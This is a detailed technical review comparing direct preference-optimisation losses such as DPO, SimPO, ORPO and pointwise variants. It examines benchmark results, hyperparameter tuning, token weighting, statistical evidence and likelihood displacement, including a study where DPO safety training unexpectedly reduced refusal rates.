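The models were trained on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of simulated human feedback, with 30% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared their answers with the SFT model's, and the table shows their win rates in per cent. β-DPO adjusts β during training, and SamS selects which pairs to train on in each batch.

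| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 | 46.3 |
| rDPO | 62.1 | 50.4 |
| β-DPO | 63.2 | 50.2 |
| SamS | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| PORT | 67.6 | 53.6 |

PORT clearly outperformed DPO on both models, but on Qwen3-4B it only matched SamS, which doesn't weight tokens. The comparison included no other token-weighted methods.

It is unclear how much PORT's token weights contributed. With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0. γ multiplies the whole weighted margin, so setting it to 1.5 has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15. On validation pairs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 at ρ = 0.3 more than tripled the average margin, while varying ρ at γ = 1.5 changed it by less than a fifth. The search did not include ρ = 0, which would have removed the token weights and left only the change in β.

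The safety results are weaker still. After training on Anthropic-HH with 40% of the labels flipped, a classifier judged 53% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 48% for the best alternative and 38% for DPO. With only 100 prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 5 points. The classifier can also judge irrelevant responses safe. In the paper's example of a harmless response, a user asks about pushing a sister into a river, and the PORT model writes about Mother's Day and a visit to a winery.

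### Do token weights escape the near-equivalence argument?

The argument that the choice of loss hardly matters depends on all losses sharing the same two gradients per pair, one for each response, and on the model and data fixing those gradients. Neither condition holds when tokens get different weights. A pair of 300-token responses has 600 token gradients, and the method determines how to combine them.

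This makes different results possible, but the method still has to choose useful directions. The two-number description still fits GAW-PO and PORT fairly well because their formulas keep the weights within narrow ranges.

Chen and colleagues included TI-DPO in the runs described earlier, which used the same learning rate for every method on a given model. The table shows average scores across the six benchmarks.

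| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 44.80 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 36.44 | 45.28 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 45.30 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 45.52 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 43.72 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 45.07 |

On Mistral, TI-DPO beat DPO by 12 points but scored about the same as SimPO and DIL-BCE, which weight all tokens in a response equally. The DPO run appears to have failed, since its score of 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, is close to guessing. Reward calibration, which has no token weights, recovered all of the lost performance. On Qwen, TI-DPO again scored in the middle of the group.

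The main comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues gave similar results. Apart from GAW-PO, the token-weighted methods scored between 40.52 and 41.34, and the whole-response losses scored between 40.29 and 41.02. TIS-DPO's lead over DPO is only about one and a half standard errors. The TIS-DPO and TI-DPO runs also included a KL term from another method, TDPO. That term by itself changes the direction of the rejected gradient, so these two scores do not isolate the effect of token weights.

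None of these experiments tuned the learning rate and β for both kinds of method, although tuning can change scores by more than the difference between methods. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's score by 5.8 points, six times its lead over DPO in the main comparison. The uniform control, which has no token-specific weights, scored 4.7 points above DPO at its default settings.

The best evidence that weighting tokens differently helps is GAW-PO's 2.1-point advantage over that control, since both used the same β, learning rate and average weight. But the control's weight ratio came from GAW-PO, and its β was the one at which GAW-PO did best. Tuning β, the learning rate and the ratio for the uniform weight might narrow the gap.

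## Controlled comparisons of tuned losses

To compare losses fairly, researchers need to train each one from the same starting model on the same pairs and search for its best settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for eight losses. Four are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), and the researchers class the other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) as pointwise. They trained ORPO and ASFT without their SFT terms and with an adjustable β, which improved both.

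### Setup

For instruction following, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then trained a separate copy of each model on UltraFeedback for each loss. For summarisation, they did the same with the 3B model and the TL;DR data. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates from 3 × 10^−7 to 10^−6, and reported the best result.

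One run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days, enough for roughly 330 to 650 such runs.

### Summarisation and instruction following

On TL;DR, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each model with the dataset's reference summaries. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. Seven of the eight losses raised this to between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT raised it to 87.2%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest, but the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the order of the top seven could be due to chance. The test is also a poor way to separate the models because nearly all of them win about 90% of the time.

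UltraFeedback is harder. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent, with the four pairwise losses first.

| Loss | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
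| ORPO | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the two groups' averages differ by 5.1 points, while the four pairwise losses lie within 1.4 points of one another. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one in ordinary win rate and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations scored by the model Kimi K2.5. The pairwise losses tended to have higher win rates at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, so they didn't win simply by moving further from it.

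The ordering was the same with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but the gap between the groups was smaller. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 23.1% and Cal-DPO's was 22.5%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report no clear separation between pairwise and pointwise losses for the 3B model. That is fair for the length-controlled win rate, but on Arena-Hard all four pairwise losses were ahead at 3B too, and the gap was smaller than at 8B partly because the 3B model's scores were low. On Arena-Hard, the average pointwise loss achieved 73% of the average pairwise loss's gain over SFT at 3B and 72% at 8B. On the length-controlled win rate, it achieved 92% and 71%. The relative advantage of pairwise losses therefore grew with model size on the length-controlled win rate but stayed about the same on Arena-Hard.

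This matters for the prompt-bias hypothesis, which depends on the gap being small at 3B. The paper's explanation has also changed. In the first version, from 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggested that the smaller model lacked the capacity to use pairwise comparisons well, and that more capacity would increase the advantage of these comparisons. In the 2026 version, the advantage disappears again once a model is strong enough for its task.

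### Mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 52,864 pairs of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A program can check the final answers, so no language model had to act as judge.

At 14B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss. Average accuracy over six benchmarks ranged from 31.5% to 32.8% for the pairwise losses and from 30.8% to 31.0% for the pointwise ones. At 7B, the ranges were 28.9% to 30.2% and 28.4% to 29.4%. They overlapped only because of SimPO; the other three pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones.

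The results differ between benchmarks in a way that the averages don't show. The next table gives each group's mean accuracy in per cent, leaving out two AIME competitions on which none of the trained models exceeded 3%.

| Benchmark | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| MATH500 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 50.8 |
| AMC23 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
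| Minerva | 19.1 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 20.6 |

The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses made almost no difference on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. Cal-DPO had the highest GSM8K score at 14B. On MATH500, which contains harder competition problems, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one at both sizes. Testing only on GSM8K would have made the two kinds of loss look equally good.

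### The same score in both kinds of loss

The eight losses differ in more than how they compare the responses. NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO use log-ratios like DPO, but each has its own weight curve, and none is the plain pointwise logistic loss that would be DPO's counterpart. ORPO and ASFT match each other more closely, because both apply a logistic loss to the same log-odds. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on both benchmarks.

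Gorbatovski and colleagues added two more matched pairs in the mathematics setting, one using AlphaPO's score and the other using the forward-KL score. Each pair consists of a pairwise logistic loss and a pointwise one. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Score | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
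| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons. The differences at 7B are small, and for AlphaPO and forward KL they are within the noise. At 14B they range from 0.9 to 2.4 points.

The AlphaPO comparison is not quite fair to the pointwise loss, which treats a score of zero as the boundary between good and bad responses. AlphaPO's score is always negative, so even an excellent chosen response falls below that boundary. With the best settings for the 14B pointwise run (β = 0.5 and α = 0.5), a chosen response with a length-normalized probability of 0.4 scores −0.58, and a rejected one at 0.3 scores −0.83. The logistic factor in the weight is then 0.64 for the chosen response and 0.30 for the rejected one. The pairwise loss gives both responses the same factor because it uses only the difference between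 their scores. Adding a constant to the score would fix this problem with the pointwise loss, but AlphaPO did not try it.

The forward-KL score is also always negative, but at the tuned β of 0.005 it starts so close to zero that the boundary makes little difference at first.

The search was also narrower for AlphaPO at 14B. The best pointwise run used the lowest α and β in the search, and its accuracy was no higher than at 7B, so lower values might have helped.

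### How strong is the evidence?

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test on the difference between the pairwise and pointwise losses. The test divides the eight scores into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways and counts how many divisions produce a difference at least as large as the actual one. If all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, only the actual division produces a difference that large, so p is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can give.

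The 8B model reached that minimum p-value on all four measures. The 3B model also reached it on Arena-Hard and the ordinary win rate, which doesn't fit well with the description of those results as unclear. Its other p-values were 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench. The same calculation for the 7B mathematics averages gives 3/70, or 0.043.

With eight tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require p to be below 0.006, and this test cannot produce a value that low. The four measures were also taken on the same trained models, so they are not independent evidence.

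A more basic problem is that the test treats the losses as interchangeable. DPO, SimPO and ORPO use the same formula with different scores, so they could all do well for a reason other than being pairwise. In the extreme case where the losses in each group always perform alike, the experiment would have only two independent observations, and every pairwise loss would beat every loss in the other group half the time by chance. The repetition of the result across Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, on two kinds of task, is more convincing than any of the p-values.

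The searches were uneven, but this does not explain the result. On Llama 3.1 8B, they covered one learning rate and seven values of β for SimPO, three learning rates for DPO and IPO, and four for the other losses. In total, the pairwise losses had 67 runs and the pointwise losses had 112. Each reported score is the best of its search on the benchmark itself, so the extra runs favoured the pointwise group by giving it more chances of a lucky score.

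The range of learning rates is a greater concern. On the same model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate in the search, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. A wider range could have narrowed or widened the gap.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is not due to a single lucky setting. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best configurations of each loss on the 8B model, the lowest pairwise average was 25.7% and the highest pointwise average was 22.8%.

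They do not report repeated training runs with different seeds. The four seeds in the mathematics experiments appear to vary only how the finished model samples its answers. The instruction-following results rely on language models as judges. All the training used a fixed set of pairs, and they state that their conclusions may not carry over to training that collects new responses as it goes.

### Differences within a class

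The paper's title calls the differences between direct alignment algorithms a blur, yet its abstract presents one difference as the main determinant of quality, as does a summary for general readers by Gorbatovski and colleagues. The title and abstract are consistent if the title refers to losses of the same kind. On Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rates of the pairwise losses are indeed hard to tell apart.

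IPO's results show how much tuning can affect a loss's score. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on Mistral 7B, IPO scored about 10 points below SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model, datasets and benchmark, and IPO with a β of 0.001 reached 24.5%, slightly ahead of SimPO. The IPO formula was the same in both comparisons, so its earlier score reflected the settings more than the loss.

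But some differences between the losses are clear. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral model trained with SimPO won 22.3% of comparisons and the one trained with IPO won 15.9%, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. That gap is twice the one between IPO and Cal-DPO, which won 12.7%. SimPO and IPO are both pairwise, so something other than the class of loss caused the larger gap.

ORPO's ranking on the 8B model depends on the measure. Its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.6%, against 23.7% for DPO, but correcting for length reduced this lead from 4.9 points to 1.4, so longer answers probably account for much of it. ORPO also had the highest single length-controlled score of the eight losses, but its average across three configurations was the lowest of the pairwise losses, so it was more sensitive to its settings.

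### Twenty variants without tuning

By contrast, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each and without tuning each loss separately. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs built from the model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. The table shows test accuracy for some of the variants. The model scored 31.2% before this training.

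| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use DPO.

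The data support a weaker conclusion. With five seeds, a typical standard deviation of 2 points and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true advantage of about 7 points to have an 80% chance of passing, although Li states that five seeds are enough to detect differences of 1 point. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points failed the test, but that doesn't show that its true advantage is zero.

Taken together, the variants differ more than variation between seeds would explain. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the 18 remaining averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while seed variation alone would produce about 1.1. So the losses did train different models at these settings, but this experiment can't tell us whether they would still differ after tuning.

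SimPO's last place is a good example. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which he described as published defaults, but this β is far below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. At Li's settings, the chosen response's mean log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected response's by 5 before the scaled margin reaches γ. With realistic differences of about 1, the logistic factor in SimPO's weight stays near 0.6, so the push against the rejected response hardly weakens even when the model has learned the pair well.

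A fault in the training code had made supposedly different seeds process the data in the same order. Li found and fixed it, then reran five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SFT scored 54.4%, IPO 52.2%, KTO 51.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. In the 20-variant study, however, 12 variants still ended with identical losses for all five seeds, although every variant's accuracy differed between seeds. It is therefore unclear what the standard deviations in that study measure.

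Li also trained larger models and found that the ranking reversed. At 7B, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO, IPO and KTO, and SFT came last with 76.4%. These runs updated only small adapter matrices, but a comparison at 3B suggested that this did not cause the reversal. Answer formatting explains most of it, because the main scoring rule requires the answer in a set format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and SFT's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, which narrows the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6.

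Results on other tests support the same conclusion. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and SimPO rose from last to second. Much of what these runs taught the model seems to have been how to present an answer to a GSM8K question.

The study neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage of pairwise losses. Cal-DPO and KTO did slightly better than DPO at 1.5B, but KTO did worse than all three pairwise losses at 7B. GSM8K is also the benchmark on which Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of loss. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi et al., 2024) is an earlier comparison that used fewer losses, one model size and a fixed β, so there it is also hard to separate the effect of a loss from the effect of its settings.

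Sun and colleagues' RPO experiments, described earlier, offer some support at a larger scale, because tuned KTO trailed DPO at both 8B and 70B.

### Does successful optimisation matter more than the objective?

The results of a tuned comparison depend on both the objective a loss defines and how well training with that loss works. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that how well training works often matters more. They claim that preference data alone justify only one kind of evaluation, a form of win rate, which measures how often people prefer the model's responses to a competitor's. Methods that maximise win rate directly, including RLHF, should therefore have an advantage over DPO.

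DPO's loss can fall while the win rate gets worse. If a training step improves the ranking of two responses in the dataset but also makes a bad response outside it more likely, the loss reflects only the improvement. Using fresh samples does not fully solve this, because DPO's logistic loss measures how well the model predicts preferences, not the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing between checkpoints of a DPO run by win rate rather than loss.

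The theoretical advantage did not appear in their experiments, which trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets and used a separate model as the true judge of preferences for both labelling and evaluation. RLHF did much worse than its optimal solution would have, and giving it direct access to the judge did not help. DPO came close to expectations when β was large but fell short when β was small.

They then varied the win-rate objective, using three transformations of the preference probability, three ways of estimating it and four values of β, for a total of 36 settings per dataset. Win rates ranged from about 34% to 70%. None of these choices reliably predicted the win rate, but the training loss did. Runs that reached a lower loss tended to have higher win rates (rank correlation, p < 0.0001), even though the losses were not on a common scale.

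A few failed runs could produce much of this correlation, since failed training harms both the loss and the win rate. The experiment also used only reinforcement learning. It cannot simply be repeated across direct alignment losses, because a loss of 0.5 means something different for DPO than for IPO, and Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO's loss does not reliably predict win rate.

Still, the idea is consistent with how much tuning affects these losses. On TL;DR, the gain from tuning ASFT's β was about eight times the difference between the best and worst of the eight tuned losses. If a pairwise loss is easier to train well over the same range of learning rates, it will do better in a comparison like the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues, even if a pointwise loss has an equally good optimum. Their experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the prompt-bias one.

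### Loss against data

Experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the choice of loss and other choices. The table uses length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Worst to best pairwise loss | 1.4 |
| DPO after SFT on UltraChat instead of UltraFeedback's chosen responses | 3.4 |
| Average pointwise to average pairwise loss | 5.1 |
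| DPO on Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 3.2 3B | 15.4 |
| SFT alone to SFT followed by DPO | 16.6 |

The figure for SFT data compares two separate experiments, which may have used different DPO settings, and UltraChat is more than three times as large as the other dataset. Even so, the choice of SFT data seems to matter more than the choice among pairwise losses, though less than the choice between the two classes.

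*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and compares publicly available preference datasets, using reward scores to judge the quality of their pairs. UltraMix, a mixture selected in this way, outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks. Removing poor pairs can therefore be more useful than adding new ones, which varying only the loss would not show.

The source of the responses can matter as much as which ones developers keep. In Li's 1.5B experiments, a form of GRPO that sampled new solutions during training scored 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO on solutions collected beforehand. GRPO took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5B, the advantage disappeared, with 32.5% for GRPO and 34.0% for DPO, perhaps because a model that small rarely produces a correct solution to learn from. GRPO and DPO also use different objectives, so the 8.9-point gain at 1.5B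 isn't purely an effect of fresh data. Sun and colleagues kept the loss fixed, so their gain from new samples is better evidence that fresh data helps.

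## Does protecting the chosen response's likelihood make a better model?

Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning seem to support opposite choices of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that tuned pairwise losses produce better models than tuned pointwise ones. Chen and colleagues found that losses with a separate term for each response more often keep the chosen response's likelihood up while the rejected one's falls, which they treat as the pattern to aim for.

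The two findings conflict only if a higher chosen likelihood makes a better model. If it does, pointwise losses should have done better in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, but they did worse. Chen and colleagues don't fully commit to this premise, calling the pattern a natural aim after SFT but "not universally optimal". Many developers act as if the premise were true. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron added an SFT term partly to stop the chosen likelihood from falling.

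### Benign and catastrophic displacement

The best evidence for the premise comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it likelihood displacement when the chosen responses' average log-probability falls along with the loss. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

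Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. Each answer is a single token. After a short SFT stage, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. The last column lists words that gained probability. Some are the chosen word with different capitalization or a leading space, which makes it a separate token.

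| Model | Preference | Chosen probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | no, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, maybe, no, never |

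How far the chosen response's probability falls is a poor guide to how much harm the fall does. Llama's probability for "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it shifted to other spellings of the same answer. Gemma's probability for "No" fell much less, but some of it shifted to the opposite answer.

A chosen response of one token can lose probability under DPO, even though DPO's direct effect on the logits is to raise the chosen token's and lower the rejected token's. This can happen because each logit in a full model is the inner product of a hidden vector, computed from the prompt, and the token's unembedding vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which also changes the logits of all other tokens.

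Suppose the unembeddings are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden value in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. Each unit of movement changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1 respectively. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but the logit of "Yes" rises most. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.85, "Yes" with 0.10 and "Never" with 0.05, the log-probability of "No" initially falls by 0.15 per unit of movement, while that of "Yes" rises by 1.85. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up and can offset the fall.

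### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then looked for the same effect in safety training, using DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used PairRM to choose between two responses of the same kind. They trained on 85% of the prompts.

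The models refused less often after training. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so much of the DPO training lowered the likelihood of one refusal relative to another. The likelihood of the chosen refusals fell too, and probability moved to answers that complied with the request.

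The refusal rate could have fallen because the chosen refusals lost likelihood or because the loss pushed directly against the rejected ones. Adding an SFT term helps separate these explanations, because it puts more weight on the chosen responses while keeping the same pairs and the same push against the rejected ones. The term prevented the drop in refusals, so protecting the chosen likelihood did make a better model on this dataset.

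Filtering the data raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar. This filter mostly keeps pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so it also removes much of the training against refusals.

The filter uses a score based on hidden vectors. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

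⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

Under DPO, the chosen likelihood falls when ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_w‖² is positive. The score has the same form but uses hidden vectors instead of gradients, so computing it takes only a forward pass. Razin and colleagues trained on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback with different scores. The chosen likelihood fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which *Smaug* had linked to the fall, did not predict it. For the refusal data, they used a length-normalized version of the score because the original tends to be high when the rejected response is longer.

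### The better of two mediocre answers

Refusing a harmful request is a good response, and complying, the main alternative, is a bad one. Many preference pairs lack such a clear contrast. If both responses are ordinary samples from the model, the chosen one may be only the better of two mediocre answers, in which case an improved model should write it less often.

The optimal model in DPO's derivation can make most chosen responses less likely than the reference model does. It gives a response a log-ratio of R/β − log Z, so a response becomes more likely only if its reward R exceeds β log Z. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Z is the average of exp(R/β), about 2,200, which puts the threshold at 0.77. If the chosen response is the better of two random samples, its reward falls below the threshold, and the optimal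 model makes it less likely, with a probability of 0.77², or 59%. The average log-ratio is −1.0 for chosen responses and −4.4 for rejected ones.

Part of this result holds for any rewards. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one, so it cannot be positive. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model, the chosen log-ratio can rise on average only if the rejected one falls by at least as much. A model can violate this limit on its training pairs by memorising the chosen responses, but not on new pairs.

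The limit does not apply when the chosen responses come from a better source, such as a stronger model or a human expert. Yuan and colleagues say the ideal behaviour is unclear when both responses come from a model still in training.

### Likelihood over-optimisation

Shi and colleagues examined how the likelihood of the chosen responses relates to the quality of the model's answers. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a larger private dataset. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. A reward model scored the answers to 433 prompts, and they converted the difference between each answer's score and GPT-3.5-Turbo's into a probability that the trained model's answer would win.

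The win probability was usually highest when the chosen likelihood was in the middle of its range. At both model sizes, a parabola fitted the relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line. A wider gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods did not reliably raise the win probability. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps were often followed by a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps.

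These results show that the chosen likelihood alone is a poor measure of quality, but they don't establish that lowering it improves a model. A smaller β or longer training changes the chosen likelihood, but also how far the model moves in every other respect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, as the KL divergence from the reference model changes.

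Shi and colleagues came closer to changing only the likelihood by adding an SFT term to DPO. They trained models with three values of β and four weights on the term. The term barely affected the win probability where it barely affected the chosen response's likelihood, and the model could still get worse when the term did raise that likelihood.

They suggest that a modest fall helps because it makes the model's answers more varied. To detect when the fall has gone too far, they tracked the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which is high when those tokens are about equally likely. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when win probability peaked. The late fall in entropy is consistent with the increasingly peaked predictions that Ren and Sutherland observed under DPO. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens lost probability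 to less likely ones, which also made the answers worse.

### Benchmark results of reward calibration

Reward calibration offers another test because it rebalances the two weights during training, which changes the likelihood curves without changing the data or the base loss. The table shows Chen and colleagues' average benchmark scores without calibration and the change when they added it. The averages cover six benchmarks for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four for Pythia-2.8B.

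| Loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 (+12.18) | 44.80 (+0.48) | 26.91 (+1.86) |
| SimPO | 36.36 (+0.01) | 45.52 (+0.26) | 26.54 (+2.30) |
| CPO | 35.86 (+0.39) | 45.30 (+0.01) | 29.17 (+0.36) |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 (0.00) | 45.07 (+0.11) | 27.13 (+1.31) |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 (−0.05) | 43.72 (+1.33) | 28.30 (+0.42) |
| DDRO | 16.53 (+19.81) | 45.25 (−0.05) | 29.63 (−1.35) |
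| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 (+0.15) | 45.12 (+0.23) | 27.36 (+1.42) |

The two very large gains on Mistral-7B seem to have arisen because training failed without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models had the same scores on three tests: 11.66 on MMLU-Pro (difficult knowledge questions), 29.12 on BBH (reasoning tasks) and 22.70 on ARC. The MMLU-Pro and ARC scores are close to what guessing would produce. Two different losses are unlikely to give identical scores unless both models had stopped distinguishing between the answer options.

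A complete collapse could explain DDRO's zeros on both mathematics tests, but not DPO's other scores. DPO scored a normal 37.60 on GSM8K, and calibration changed that by only 0.61. Its scores on MATH and on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were also normal. Almost all of the 12-point gain therefore comes from the three tests with the suspicious scores.

A model seems unlikely to lose the ability to answer school science questions but still solve word problems as well as before. The result is even stranger because a second DPO run, with two passes over the data instead of one, scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The learning rate was constant, so the longer run should have been in much the same state halfway through as the shorter run was at its end. A fault in evaluating or saving the one-pass model would explain this more easily than a collapse that the second pass reversed.

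All the other Mistral runs, with or without calibration, scored between 35.86 and 36.44. Chen and colleagues also list a baseline of 36.13, apparently the model before preference training. Preference training barely changed the average score under any loss that worked, so we can't tell from these tests which loss worked best.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores don't match the likelihood curves. Under DPO, calibration stopped the chosen response's likelihood from gradually falling but raised the score by only 0.48 points. DIL-BCE's likelihoods were already fairly stable and calibration changed them little, yet its score rose the most, by 1.33 points. Without calibration, DIL-BCE had the lowest score of the seven losses, although Chen and colleagues present it as an example of well-behaved training.

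The Pythia-2.8B results support the premise better. DPO, SimPO and TI-DPO, which all lowered the chosen likelihood, had the three lowest scores, and calibration raised those scores by 1.3 to 2.3 points. These gains are probably more than noise, because changing a smoothing constant in the method moved calibrated DPO's average by only about half a point. But DDRO without calibration had the highest score in the column, even though its likelihoods did not separate as intended, and calibration lowered that score.

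Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3.2 judge Pythia-2.8B's open-ended answers. Calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56%, apparently against ordinary DPO, and calibrated DIL-BCE had a win rate of 51.43% against its own baseline. The DPO gain is large, and it comes from the kind of test that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. However, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^−4, at least 100 times the rates Gorbatovski and colleagues searched, and did not tune it for each loss. A lower rate might have improved ordinary DPO as much as calibration did.

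### Results for losses that protect the chosen response

Cho and colleagues compared DPO with three losses that add protection for the chosen response. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format, without using a judge model. The models in the IFEval columns were trained on UltraFeedback, and those in the GSM8K column on a dataset of reasoning problems.

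| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

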